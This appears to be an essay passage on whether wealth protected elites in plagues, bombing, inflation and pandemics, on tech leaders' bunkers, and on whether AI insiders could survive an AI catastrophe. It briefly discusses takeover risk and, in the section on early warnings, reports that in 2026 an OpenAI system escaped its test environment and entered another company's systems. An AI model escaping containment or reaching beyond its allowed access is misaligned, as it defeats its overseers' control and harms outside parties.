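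To explain the second fall, the plague would have had to eliminate about 64% of the poor households and 34% of the others, assuming that 40% of all these households disappeared and the survivors' wealth did not change. That is a risk ratio of about 0.53 for the better-off. The gap is large but believable, since close to 20% of the members of Venice's Great Council, the assembly of its nobles, died in 1630. Migration or changes in the tax records over those fifty years could explain part of the fall instead.

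A pandemic that kills a much smaller share of people can make survivors poorer without making labour scarce. According to Alfani's summary, for every person in Sweden who died in the 1918 influenza, about four became poor enough to seek help from poorhouses.

### Bombing and wealth in Britain

Bombing destroys property as well as killing people, so it might reduce the wealth of those who own the most. Heldring, Robinson and Whitfill (2022), in *The Second World War, Inequality and the Social Contract in Britain*, tested this with the locations of more than 30,000 German raids. They measured wealth in England and Wales from 1930 to 1954 using probate records, which list what people owned when they died. They compared changes in inequality in the more heavily bombed half of about 600 districts with changes in the other half. Their main analysis left out London.

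On average, bombing had almost no effect on inequality. In most years the estimated effect on the Gini index, which averaged 0.81, was around 0.01, too small to distinguish from zero. In the north, however, the index was about 0.025 lower in heavily bombed districts in almost every year after the bombing began, while in the south there was no effect.

Heldring and colleagues suggest that raids on the north concentrated on ports and industrial centres and destroyed businesses that never recovered. Average wealth fell in the heavily bombed northern districts and stayed lower, which supports this explanation. Inequality there seems to have fallen because the rich lost property rather than the poor gaining it.

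The northern result is less certain than the average one. The estimate was statistically significant at the 5% level in only four of the years studied. The researchers measured northern wealth against 1937 instead of 1938, because 1938 was an unusual year there. Probate records cover only 30% to 70% of deaths, depending on the year, and leave out the poorest people. They also give the owner's address rather than the location of the property, so a bomb on a Newcastle factory could reduce the wealth of someone in London. The researchers looked for such an effect among Londoners and found none.

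Bombing also increased the swing towards the Labour Party in the 1945 election, by about four percentage points in heavily bombed areas. Rich people who kept their houses through the Blitz could still face higher taxes afterwards from a government that bombed voters had helped to elect.

### Savings and shares in Germany and Russia

Germany's rich lost much of their wealth after the First World War, though the fighting destroyed almost none of the country's buildings or factories. *Wealth and its Distribution in Germany, 1895-2018* (Albers, Bartels and Schularick, 2022) estimates that between 1913 and 1927, savings lost 85% of their value and company equity lost 57%. A family with 100,000 marks in 1913, half in savings and half in shares, would have been left with the equivalent of about 29,000.

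Inflation caused most of the loss of savings. The government had borrowed heavily to pay for the war, and by late 1923 prices had risen so far that money saved before the war was almost worthless. Borrowers gained at lenders' expense, and someone who had bought a house with a large mortgage could end up owning it almost outright. *The Debt-Inflation Channel of the German (Hyper) Inflation* (2025), by Brunnermeier, Correia and colleagues, found that companies with more debt at the start of the inflation did better on the stock market than those with less. Some lenders recovered a little because Germany still had a parliament and courts, and a 1925 law restored many mortgages to part of their original value, usually a quarter.

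The richest 1% of Germans saw their share of the country's wealth fall by more than 11 percentage points between 1914 and 1934, partly because the Great Depression reduced the value of their businesses. After the Second World War, West Germany imposed a levy of about 50% on the wealth that people still owned in 1948, though they could pay it over 30 years. Albers and colleagues estimate that the levy reduced the top 1%'s share by about 3 percentage points, as much as wartime destruction and the dismantling of factories did. Even so, the richest 1% still owned about a quarter of the country's wealth.

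Russia's rich lost far more after the revolution of 1917. The Bolsheviks abolished private ownership of land that year and cancelled the old government's debts in early 1918. They took over banks and large factories, and later tried to run the economy without markets or money. Industrial production fell to about a fifth of its pre-war level, and Moscow and Petrograd had lost more than half their people by 1920. Diversifying across land, bonds and shares would have given a Russian family little protection, because the same government had rejected claims to all three. Property abroad was safer for owners who could reach it.

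### When the state fails too

Elites usually kept much of their property through past disasters, most likely because their states survived. Even in 1349, English royal officials kept holding inquiries into dead landholders' estates. Hamburg's central bank reopened on the seventh day after the 1943 raids. Essential Scholars' *Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2023) describes Hirshleifer's survey of historical disasters for the US Air Force, which found no general descent into savagery where property was fairly secure and governments avoided economy-wide price controls. In *Economic Recovery* (1965), Hirshleifer expected hardship after a nuclear war but saw no reason in the historical record to be pessimistic about eventual recovery.

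But these cases may be a poor guide to a disaster in which states and markets fail. Hamburg could get help from the rest of Germany, and most medieval Europeans lived close to the land that fed them, whereas a modern city depends on distant farms, electricity and electronic payments. The worst collapses are also the least likely to appear in the surviving records, because property-tax registers can show how the rich fared only where a government kept taxing property. Hirshleifer himself wrote that private individuals can hardly protect themselves against a disaster that threatens a whole society, except perhaps by emigrating.

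Property rights survived the Black Death, which killed half the population, but disappeared in Russia when a much smaller share died. Forecasting what a fortune would be worth therefore requires judging who would hold power afterwards, as well as estimating the death toll.

Even if the courts recover, they may recover too late to help the owner. After German reunification in 1990, families could reclaim many of the houses and businesses that East Germany had taken from them, but many of the original owners had died by then. Someone who needs food in the first winter after a disaster has to own something that people will accept in exchange for food at that time.

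## Private shelters and isolated places

A private shelter lets its owner spend money before a disaster, while builders and suppliers still accept it. For the shelter to save anyone, the owner needs enough warning and a way to get there. Until the danger passes, the shelter has to keep out infection and attackers and supply food, water, power and medicine, and the staff have to stay loyal.

If each of the six steps has a 90% chance of working, given that the earlier ones worked, the chance that all six work is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. At 80% a step, it is about 26%. These percentages are only illustrations, but they show why one strong feature, such as a blast-resistant door, is a poor guide to whether the people behind it would survive.

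### What technology leaders have said and built

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the *New Yorker* in 2016 that he prepared for survival, mainly because of threats such as a lethal synthetic virus or an attack by AI. Analytics India Magazine repeats his list of supplies, which included guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur, California. In 2025 he told the comedian Theo Von that he had heavily reinforced concrete basements but nothing he would call a bunker, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI CEO reveals his safety plan amid 'people dropping bombs again'*. Business Insider reported that Altman had earlier joked that a bunker would not help in an AI catastrophe.

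Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly told colleagues in 2023 that they would "definitely" build a bunker before releasing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He added that going into the bunker would be optional. Fortune (2025) took the remarks from the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. An extract on the site Slashdot attributes them to a researcher who was present, and two other people told Hao that Sutskever often mentioned such a bunker. His reason was that governments would want the technology, so the scientists who built it would need protection. This is fairly good evidence that he said it, but nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI built a bunker.

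The best-documented shelter belongs to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. In 2023 *Wired* reported that his estate on the Hawaiian island of Kauai would include an underground shelter of about 5,000 square feet. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the report, the shelter would have its own energy and food supplies, an escape hatch and what appeared to be a blast-resistant door. Zuckerberg did not dispute that the shelter existed, but he denied that it was a doomsday bunker and compared it to a basement. According to The News, his spokesperson said that the county encouraged homeowners to build shelters and had once offered a tax break for hurricane-resistant rooms. This is plausible, since Kauai has hurricanes.

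A *Wired* reporter told Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2025) that spending on the estate had probably passed $300 million, close to the county's 2024 operating budget. The estate now covers more than 2,300 acres (Fortune, 2026).

Claims about New Zealand are harder to confirm. The investor Peter Thiel became a citizen in 2011 and later bought a 477-acre former sheep station at Wanaka. AI Newspaper Today's *Why Are Tech Billionaires Building Doomsday Bunkers?* notes that many people saw the purchase as a bolt-hole. In 2022 the local council refused permission for a lodge there. A story about bunkers that Silicon Valley entrepreneurs had buried in New Zealand relies on claims by a Texas company that sells bunkers. Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn, guessed that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some "apocalypse insurance", though for some of them this may be little more than a holiday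 home.

### Getting there in time

A warning can come too late for people to reach a shelter, or so early that they leave before the danger arrives. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, points out that American officials might not have time to enter their own bunkers if missiles were already on the way. In Britain, most of the mothers whom the government evacuated in 1939 had gone home months before the heavy bombing began. Living in a shelter permanently would solve both problems, but the head of a large company is unlikely to do that.

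To get from his house in Palo Alto to Kauai, Zuckerberg would need a pilot willing to make the flight of about five hours and an open airport on the island. People with shelters abroad also need permission to enter the country. New Zealand closed its border to nearly all foreigners without residence rights, even if they owned a house there, on 19 March 2020, eight days after the World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic.

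In January 2021 New Zealand did let in Larry Page, a founder of Google, so that he could accompany his child, who needed hospital treatment, on a medical flight from Fiji. The next month it granted him residence under a scheme for people investing at least NZ$10 million. Wealth helped him, but only because the state was still working and officials agreed to both requests.

People who wait for clear evidence of an epidemic may bring it with them. If each of n arrivals independently has a probability p of being infected, then

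chance that at least one is infected = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 30 people enter a refuge, the chance that at least one of them is infected is 3% when one person in a thousand in the population is infected, 26% when one in a hundred is, and 79% when one in twenty is. A refuge can reduce this risk by isolating new arrivals in separate rooms until any infection would have become apparent.

### Island and town quarantines in 1918–19

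Several Pacific islands did this on a much larger scale during the 1918 influenza pandemic. In *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*, McLeod, Baker and colleagues (2008) reviewed records from 11 territories. They counted a quarantine as strict if officials monitored everyone on an arriving ship for at least a day before letting anyone land.

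| Territory | Border policy | Influenza deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Strict, 5 days | 0 |
| Tasmania | Strict, 7 days | 0.81 |
| Mainland Australia | Strict, 7 days | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | Strict, 7 days, run by Australia | under 10 |
| New Zealand | No systematic control | 7.4 |
| Fiji | Passengers without symptoms could land | 52 |
| Tahiti | Passengers without symptoms could land | 190 |
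| Western Samoa | None | about 220 |

The two Samoas provide the best comparison because their people were closely related and lived only about 80 miles apart. American Samoa, with about 8,000 inhabitants, recorded no influenza deaths, even when the disease arrived in 1920. Western Samoa lost 19% to 22% of its population, the highest death rate recorded for any country or territory in the pandemic. Shortages of food and medical help made the outbreak there worse.

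The other rows are harder to compare. New Zealand had no systematic border control, yet its death rate was far below Fiji's, which suggests that poverty, crowding and earlier immunity also mattered. McLeod and colleagues don't know why places infected late had fewer deaths, though the virus may have become milder.

Half-measures tended to fail because people can spread influenza before they have symptoms. At Cape Nome in Alaska, a health officer saw no illness among quarantined steamship passengers and released them early. Influenza then spread through the community. The town of Douglas avoided influenza until December and had only a few deaths, according to *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA*. *Back to the Future*, a review of research on the pandemic, explains that most countries that tried maritime quarantine in 1918 failed, either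 because the virus had already arrived or because people without symptoms carried it through.

Long voyages also made the successful quarantines easier. *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures* notes that an outbreak on a ship had often ended before the ship reached port. Air travel removes that advantage. By 2009 commercial airlines served every Pacific island country and territory except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands, according to *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories*.

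Isolation can make a disease deadlier once it gets in. When measles first reached some Pacific islands in the nineteenth century, it killed up to a quarter of the inhabitants. *Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century* explains that so many adults fell ill at once that few could care for the sick. Thirty people in a bunker could face the same problem if an infection put most of them in bed in the same week.

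Public authorities ran the successful quarantines. The American governor imposed the one in American Samoa, and Australia's federal government detained arriving ships. Neither quarantine depended on the wealth of the people it protected, so a dockworker in American Samoa was much safer than a rich merchant in Apia, Western Samoa's main town.

### Island states and COVID-19

Governments did the same in 2020. Baum and Adams (2022), in *Pandemic Refuges*, compile estimates of COVID-19 deaths up to 18 January 2022. New Zealand had 1.5 per 100,000 people, Australia 10.8 and Iceland 18.3, compared with 299 in the United States. Americans were therefore about 200 times as likely as New Zealanders to have died of COVID-19 by then. That gap is far wider than the one between the poorest and richest tenths of older Belgians, whose excess death rates in the first wave differed by a factor of two to three.

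Being an island was neither sufficient nor necessary for a low death rate. Trinidad and Tobago had an estimated 340 deaths per 100,000, more than the United States. China, which has land borders with 14 countries, had an estimated 0.4, although outside observers suspect that it underreported deaths. Within Australia, Western Australia recorded 0.3 deaths per 100,000, compared with 25.5 in Victoria. Western Australia kept its border restrictions until March 2022, by which time most of its adults had been vaccinated.

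Baum and Adams distinguish closed refuges, which cut off all contact, from open ones, which keep some contact with the outside and contain any outbreak that results. New Zealand was an open refuge, since ships kept bringing fuel, medicine and machine parts. A private compound that stayed open this way would depend on the same port and border officials as everyone else.

### Protection from a worse disease

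Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, consider what could protect essential workers from a lethal airborne disease that spread very quickly. For a deliberately severe case, the full report from RAND (2025), an American research organisation, sets this requirement:

inward protection × outward protection × air changes per hour ≥ 100,000

A respirator's inward protection is the factor by which it reduces the germs a worker breathes in, and its outward protection is the factor by which it reduces the germs an infected person releases into the room. Air changes measure how quickly ventilation, filters or disinfection clean the air.

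Some reusable rubber half-masks reduce incoming germs by a factor of about 200, and the researchers assume that a version with filtered exhalation would do the same for outgoing germs. If both people wear one and the room has 2.5 air changes an hour, the product is 200 × 200 × 2.5, which is the required 100,000. If the infected person wears no mask, the outward factor drops to 1 and the room needs 500 air changes an hour, far more than ordinary ventilation can provide. A rich household with excellent equipment would therefore still depend on the masks its cooks, guards and delivery drivers wore.

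A germ that could survive and multiply in the environment would be harder to avoid. Patel and colleagues propose shelters that filter incoming air and keep the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, so that air leaks outwards. People would go out only in fully enclosed suits. The researchers mainly recommend building and testing prototypes, so it would be premature to assume that a rich person could buy a shelter that worked.

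### Food, water, power and medicine

Food is the easiest supply to arrange. Humanitarian agencies plan for about 2,100 kilocalories per person per day, so 30 people would need, over two years,

30 × 730 × 2,100 ≈ 46 million kilocalories

Dry rice, wheat and beans provide roughly 3,500 kilocalories per kilogram, so the group needs about 13 tonnes. At $2 a kilogram, this food would cost about $26,000. It would fill about 17 cubic metres and, stacked two metres high, cover less than 2% of the floor of a 5,000-square-foot shelter. If everyone did heavy work and needed 3,000 kilocalories a day, the total would rise to about 19 tonnes. The group would also need fats, vitamins and a reserve in case some food spoiled.

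Water is a bigger problem. At 15 litres per person per day for drinking, cooking and washing, the group would use about 330 tonnes in two years, 25 times the weight of the food. Most shelters would therefore need a well or spring, and a pump with a power supply and spare parts.

Growing food in a sealed shelter is much harder than storing it. In 1991 eight people entered Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of greenhouses and living quarters in Arizona funded by the Texas billionaire Ed Bass. They grew most of their food but lost a lot of weight. Soil microbes used oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, and its level fell from 21% to about 14%. In early 1993 the project's managers pumped in oxygen from outside. The crew completed their two years, but people cut off from the outside world could not have received that oxygen.

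Underground gardens also produce heat. A diet of 2,100 kilocalories a day supplies about 100 watts. If lamps and plants turned 1% of their electricity into food energy, feeding 30 people would take about 300 kilowatts, nearly all of which would become heat. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) suggests piping the heat into groundwater or ice, or making food chemically, which uses less energy but may produce less pleasant meals.

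Small islands have similar weaknesses. *Step this way and escape the apocalypse* (Rushkoff, 2022) notes that they rely on deliveries by air and sea, and that solar panels and water filters need regular servicing. Even a whole country could struggle. *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes* (Boyd and Wilson, 2022) ranks New Zealand among the most resilient islands, but warns that its energy supply is precarious and that it can't make some essential components. If trade stopped, failures in these systems could lead to rapid social breakdown.

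Stored medicines cannot replace a surgeon. In 1961 Leonid Rogozov, the only doctor among 13 people at a Soviet base in Antarctica, developed appendicitis and had to remove his own appendix. He survived, but a group without a doctor would have had little chance of saving someone in his condition.

### Secrecy and guards

In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, Hanson (2007) argues that a refuge might need to be isolated, secret or well defended to survive looting, and imagines hidden rooms deep in a mine. But secrets are hard to keep. The American government hid a bunker for Congress beneath a resort in West Virginia for about three decades before a journalist exposed it in the early 1990s. Workers on Zuckerberg's estate had to sign confidentiality agreements, but details of his shelter still reached the press.

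Owners who can't stay hidden need guards. Douglas Rushkoff, an American writer on technology, says he was invited to a desert resort to speak to five very rich men from technology investing and hedge funds. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Douglas Rushkoff ’83 Explains the Post-Apocalyptic Plans of the Rich* (2022) dates the meeting to 2017. According to Rushkoff, the head of a brokerage firm said he had nearly finished an underground bunker and asked how he could keep authority over his security force after a disaster. Rushkoff says another had arranged for a dozen Navy SEALs to come to his compound at his signal.

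The rich men Rushkoff describes wondered how they would pay guards once money was worthless. They considered locking the food behind combinations only they knew, making guards wear disciplinary collars, and replacing guards with robots. Rushkoff advised them to treat their guards as friends now, but they weren't impressed. He doesn't name the men, so the story is hard for anyone else to check. The story is evidence that a few rich people took the problem seriously, but it doesn't show that most do.

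Guards strong enough to keep a hungry crowd out of a shelter are also strong enough to remove the owner. A secret lock combination might keep the owner alive for a while, but guards could threaten the owner's family to get it. In AD 193 some soldiers of the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperor's bodyguard, killed Pertinax, the emperor they served. The guard then sold the throne to Didius Julianus, a rich senator who outbid a rival. They deserted him about nine weeks later, when a general with a larger army approached Rome.

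The supply example suggests that admitting the staff's families is a better approach than locks. Suppose the 30 people are an owner's family of six and 24 guards, staff and their relatives. If the 24 threw out the family, their two years of food would last only six months longer, a fairly small reward for betrayal. But if the staff had another 30 relatives outside the gate, letting them in would cut the supply to one year. Guards would then have to choose between their employer's plan and their own families. An owner could reduce this conflict by planning for those relatives from the start, but the shelter would have to be much larger.

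Feeding neighbours could help too. JC Cole, who was trying to sell places in protected farms near New York, told Rushkoff that he was less worried about armed gangs than about a woman with a baby at the gate asking for food. He wanted to build a network of local farms so that fewer people would go hungry. Investors could join for $3 million, but nobody had done so when Rushkoff wrote about the project.

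### Outlasting the danger

Beckstead collected figures for several kinds of shelter, mostly from the early 2010s.

| Shelter | People | Stated endurance |
|---|---|---|
| American nuclear submarine | More than 100 | More than 90 days underwater |
| Swiss communal shelters | The whole population | 4.5 months of food |
| Vivos, a private company | 1,000 per site | 1 year of food |
| Radius Engineering, a private company | 8 to 200 per shelter | 6 months to 5 years |

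The companies' figures are advertising claims, and nobody seems to have tested a full private shelter for years. A more expensive shelter does not necessarily sustain people for longer. According to Rushkoff, another company, Rising S, charged from $40,000 for a small room for emergencies to $8.3 million for a model with a pool and a bowling lane.

A year's supplies would last far longer than an air raid and might be enough to wait out a single epidemic wave. But New Zealand kept some of its COVID-19 border restrictions for more than two years, and harvests could stay poor for most of a decade after a large nuclear war. The owner also must judge when it is safe to leave. In an epidemic, people who leave too early could lose everything they gained by waiting, as the health officer at Cape Nome found.

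### Saving humanity or saving the owner

Most researchers who study refuges want to prevent human extinction. Hanson uses a simple model to show when a refuge might matter. Let T be the world's population and S the severity of a disaster, measured as the number of deaths it would cause if the population were unlimited. If everyone is about equally vulnerable, deaths rise with S until everyone is dead. If people differ greatly in their ability to survive, deaths (D) might instead follow

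1/D = 1/S + 1/T

A disaster with S equal to T then kills half the population, and one nine times as severe kills 90%. Hanson says wealth in the form of stockpiles could make some people more resistant, as could distance, health and military strength. The formula is an assumption, because no recorded disaster has come close to killing everyone.

A holiday estate with a basement meets few of the conditions that researchers have suggested for a refuge that could keep humanity alive. Hanson takes 100 people living near each other as a rough minimum for humanity's survival, and suggests including hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers because such a small group could not run modern industry. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra say a refuge should ideally be isolated from the Earth's surface, whether underground, underwater or in space, and always occupied.

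Beckstead doubts that specially built refuges would add much. Submarine crews, farmers and more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples might survive anyway, and any refuge would hold only a tiny share of the world's remaining food and skills. Its main advantage might be keeping a well-supplied group together and isolated. These doubts are a strong objection to spending public money on refuges, but they matter less to a private owner, whose shelter could keep a family alive through an epidemic or a food shortage even if it made no difference to humanity's recovery.

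But Beckstead expects that a refuge would not protect its occupants from some disasters. He includes runaway AI among these because a powerful hostile force would probably have little trouble killing any survivors.

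## Could wealthy AI insiders expect to survive?

AI insiders are the founders, executives, large shareholders and senior staff of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. According to the shared-fate argument, they have strong reason to prevent an AI catastrophe because they would suffer from it too. Its proponents often add that chief executives have families, and that no fortune would save them from a disaster that killed everyone.

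The argument works only if a catastrophe would probably kill insiders, they believe this, and the belief changes what they do. Plagues, famines and wars are evidence only about whether insiders would die, and only in a non-extinction catastrophe, one that kills a tenth of humanity or more but leaves survivors, because wealth makes no difference if everyone dies. The best evidence about what insiders believe, and whether it changes what they do, is what they have said and done.

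### What insiders say they believe

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his statement that AI developers sincerely think their technology could kill everyone this decade. He added that many executives choose measured words for the press but express fear in private.

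Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed. He put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has put the risk as high as 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke in 2025 of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters well short of extinction. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, warned that people could permanently lose control of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) and that "most people could die" as a result. His warning also covers catastrophes with some survivors, in which wealth might matter.

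When an interviewer asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a 10% chance of extinction, he said he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate, but he called even that level of risk unacceptable, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026).

Other technology leaders have dismissed the danger. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* collects their statements up to 2024. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos called it overhyped in 2018. In 2023 Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Unless they have changed their minds since, the shared-fate argument gives them no reason for caution, however great the real danger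 is.

### Whether the belief changes what they do

Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested, or become his to keep, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. But he said that researchers who can see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

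Company leaders have promised restraint. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, reports that Altman would defy investors if he needed to pause or stop development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Leaders give up little by making such promises until they have to keep them. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) describes OpenAI's decisions to pause training runs while it strengthened its safeguards. Those decisions are better evidence of restraint, though a company gives up much less by pausing briefly than by stopping.

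Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's prospectus for investors as a commitment to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. By his account, the company's plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and the company warns investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The prospectus mentions the risk of extinction only briefly.

AI Impacts explains how someone who cares about humanity could still go ahead with a risky AI project. In one of its examples, a developer must either release the largest model yet or call off the project, and thinks there is a 1% chance that this model will end humanity. Calling off the project makes sense only if the developer values humanity's future more than 100 times as much as what they would lose by stopping. Many people would not, particularly if stopping would ruin their careers. AI Impacts also argued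 in 2022 that the harm might come decades after the decision, but that is a weaker reason to ignore the risk now that some insiders expect the danger within ten years.

Competition reduces the personal stake further. If an insider's decision changes the probability of a catastrophe by Δp, then

change in the insider's own risk of death = Δp × R × M

where M is the share of humanity that would die and R is the insider's risk ratio. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills 30% of humanity. With no special protection, an insider has a 3% chance of dying in it. If rivals would go ahead anyway, so that stopping one company's project lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 10% to 9%, the decision changes the insider's own risk by just 0.3 percentage points. If wealth halves the insider's risk, the change is 0.15 points. In this example, competition weakens the incentive by a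 factor of ten and wealth by a factor of two.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, accept that such reasoning plays a part but doubt it is the main explanation. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why the developers' behavior is puzzling: "If everyone dies, they die too." Yudkowsky and Soares think developers have grown used to extreme risk, are too optimistic about their own plans, and only half believe their own warnings. In 2015 Altman predicted that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but added that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Yudkowsky and Soares think this doesn't sound like someone imagining the deaths of friends and family.

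They compare AI with bridge building, where engineers aim to keep the chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. A 10% risk, the bottom of the range Amodei has given for a civilisational catastrophe, is 10,000 times that limit. They also list inventors harmed by their own inventions, such as Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer who died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded.

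They acknowledge that their account of what developers think is partly guesswork, and they have spent years arguing with these people. But Musk has said something similar about himself. In June 2025 he said he had realised that AI was coming whether he took part or not. He thought it would most likely be good, but even if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". A few people may not regard extinction as a disaster. Larry Page, a founder of Google, reportedly called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital forms of life.

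Fear can also lead someone to build AI. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, and that a careful company can lower it for everyone by setting an example. Anyone who believes this will see continuing to build AI as a way to protect themselves and their family. The shared-fate argument would then be right that insiders want to survive, but it would fail if it depends on that desire making them stop.

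Their own health may give them another reason to hurry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived an early cancer. A 60-year-old American man has roughly a 1% chance of dying in the next year, mostly from disease. If such a man thinks AI will soon prevent most of those deaths, a year's delay could seem more dangerous to him than the 0.3 points in the example above. Self-interest therefore doesn't always favour caution, although Amodei himself calls for slower progress.

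### How insiders differ from earlier elites

The leading insiders are far richer than almost anyone in the historical studies. In October 2026, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, each of its seven co-founders held about 240 million shares worth about $14 billion, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* (Forster, 2026) estimates Altman's wealth at $3.3 billion.

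Billionaires may be little safer than other wealthy AI insiders. In Kristiania, company directors and professors had death rates only slightly lower than shop assistants in the 1918 flu pandemic, and a higher title gave European nobles no consistent advantage against plague. A senior engineer and a billionaire can both work from home and leave the city. The billionaire's main additional option is a large refuge with its own staff.

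Insiders might also get an earlier warning, because they see powerful models before the public does and may recognise a dangerous one months ahead. But they don't always see trouble coming. In 2026 an OpenAI system escaped from its test environment and got into another company's systems, which Altman called OpenAI's biggest wake-up call. An early warning also helps only those who act on it, which is hard to do repeatedly because an executive who left for a remote island after every worrying test result would soon lose their job.

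Wealthy AI insiders could be among the first to receive a new treatment, especially if their own models helped design it. This would give them an advantage over the rich in the 1918 flu pandemic, when no treatment worked. But someone would still have to test and manufacture the drug, and governments might decide who received it first, as European governments did with COVID-19 vaccines.

Shares are a poor form of wealth for this kind of disaster. A medieval lord still had his fields after a plague, but an AI company's shares could collapse just when their owners needed food or a flight, if the company caused a catastrophe or its customers could no longer pay. Insiders can protect themselves by selling some shares early and buying land and supplies, but many senior staff at AI companies own shares they can't yet sell, and Anthropic's founders have promised to give most of their wealth away.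 Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's founders also have a special class of share that should let them run the company indefinitely, at least while the courts still work.

Many insiders live and work in or near San Francisco, and most of the rest in a few other large cities. They are therefore more likely to be infected early in a pandemic and to be near a target in a war. Many of their faces are also well known. Even a researcher can become famous quickly, as Coxon's post had more than 110 million views within days.

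### From the death toll to an insider's risk

Even 50,000 AI insiders would be about one in every 160,000 people. Under the formula for elite mortality, a group this small has a death rate almost exactly equal to its risk ratio multiplied by the overall death rate.

| Share of humanity that dies | Insiders' death rate if R = 0.7 | If R = 0.5 | If R = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
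| 30% | 21% | 15% | 3% |
| 60% | 42% | 30% | 6% |

Ratios of 0.7 and 0.5 have historical support. In the Blitz, the death rate in London's richer western boroughs was 0.65 to 0.75 times that in poorer ones, and the ratio for Kristiania's upper class compared with manual workers was 0.66. Both comparisons leave out the people in between, so the advantage over everyone else was probably smaller. Among older Belgians in 2020, the ratio for the richest tenth compared with the other nine-tenths was about 0.5 to 0.55. For English lords in the Black Death, which killed a far larger share of people than COVID-19 did, the range is about 0.4 to 0.8.

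No comparable evidence shows that private wealth has ever produced a ratio of 0.1. Some groups did that well or better, such as the people of American Samoa in 1918 or the Dutch Jews on the Barneveld list, but governments or officials protected them. Using 0.1 for insiders means assuming that they have a refuge that works.

A refuge would have to work reliably. Suppose an insider has a ratio of 0.5 without a refuge and is completely safe inside one. To bring the ratio down to 0.1, the refuge has to succeed 80% of the time, since 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If success depends on six separate steps, from getting a warning to keeping the guards loyal, each has to work about 96% of the time. If each worked only 90% of the time, the ratio would be 0.23.

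All these ratios could change as the death toll rises. They also compare rich people with others in the same town or country, whereas the table compares insiders with humanity as a whole. That difference matters most when a disaster hits some countries much harder than others.

### A severe pandemic

AI could make it easier to design biological weapons, and insiders' advantages look most useful in a pandemic. Most of their work needs only a computer and an internet connection. They can pay for good masks, clean air and a house with room to isolate. The rich and powerful have usually survived epidemics somewhat more often than others, even during the Black Death.

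How much this helps depends on when people notice the disease. Suppose isolation halves insiders' chance of exposure, and better health and care lower their chance of falling ill once exposed and their chance of dying once ill by a tenth each. The ratio of their risk of death to everyone else's is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.41. If the infection spreads unnoticed for weeks, insiders could be as exposed as everyone else before they isolate, which would raise the ratio to 0.81. It could be higher still if the disease starts in large, well-connected cities, as COVID-19's first wave in Europe did.

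A ratio of around 0.5 seems a reasonable guess for a pandemic that leaves essential services running. If fear of infection kept too many workers at home, savings and good health would help much less, and survival would depend more on what people had already stored.

### War and worldwide food loss

A nuclear war could threaten insiders first through the attacks and then through failed harvests. Money would help more with the food shortage, since storing two years of food for thirty people would cost about $26,000, which is trivial for a founder and affordable for most senior staff. Surviving the attacks would depend mainly on location, and many insiders live near cities, bases or data centres that an enemy might want to destroy.

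Insiders' higher risk of dying in the attacks can partly cancel out their lower risk of starvation. Suppose the attacks kill 10% of humanity and hunger kills 60% of the survivors, so that 64% of people die in all. If insiders are twice as likely to die in the attacks because of where they live, but only a third as likely to starve because they have stored food, each danger kills 20% of the insiders who face it. Their total death rate is then 1 − (0.8 × 0.8), or 36%, which is 0.56 times the rate for everyone else.

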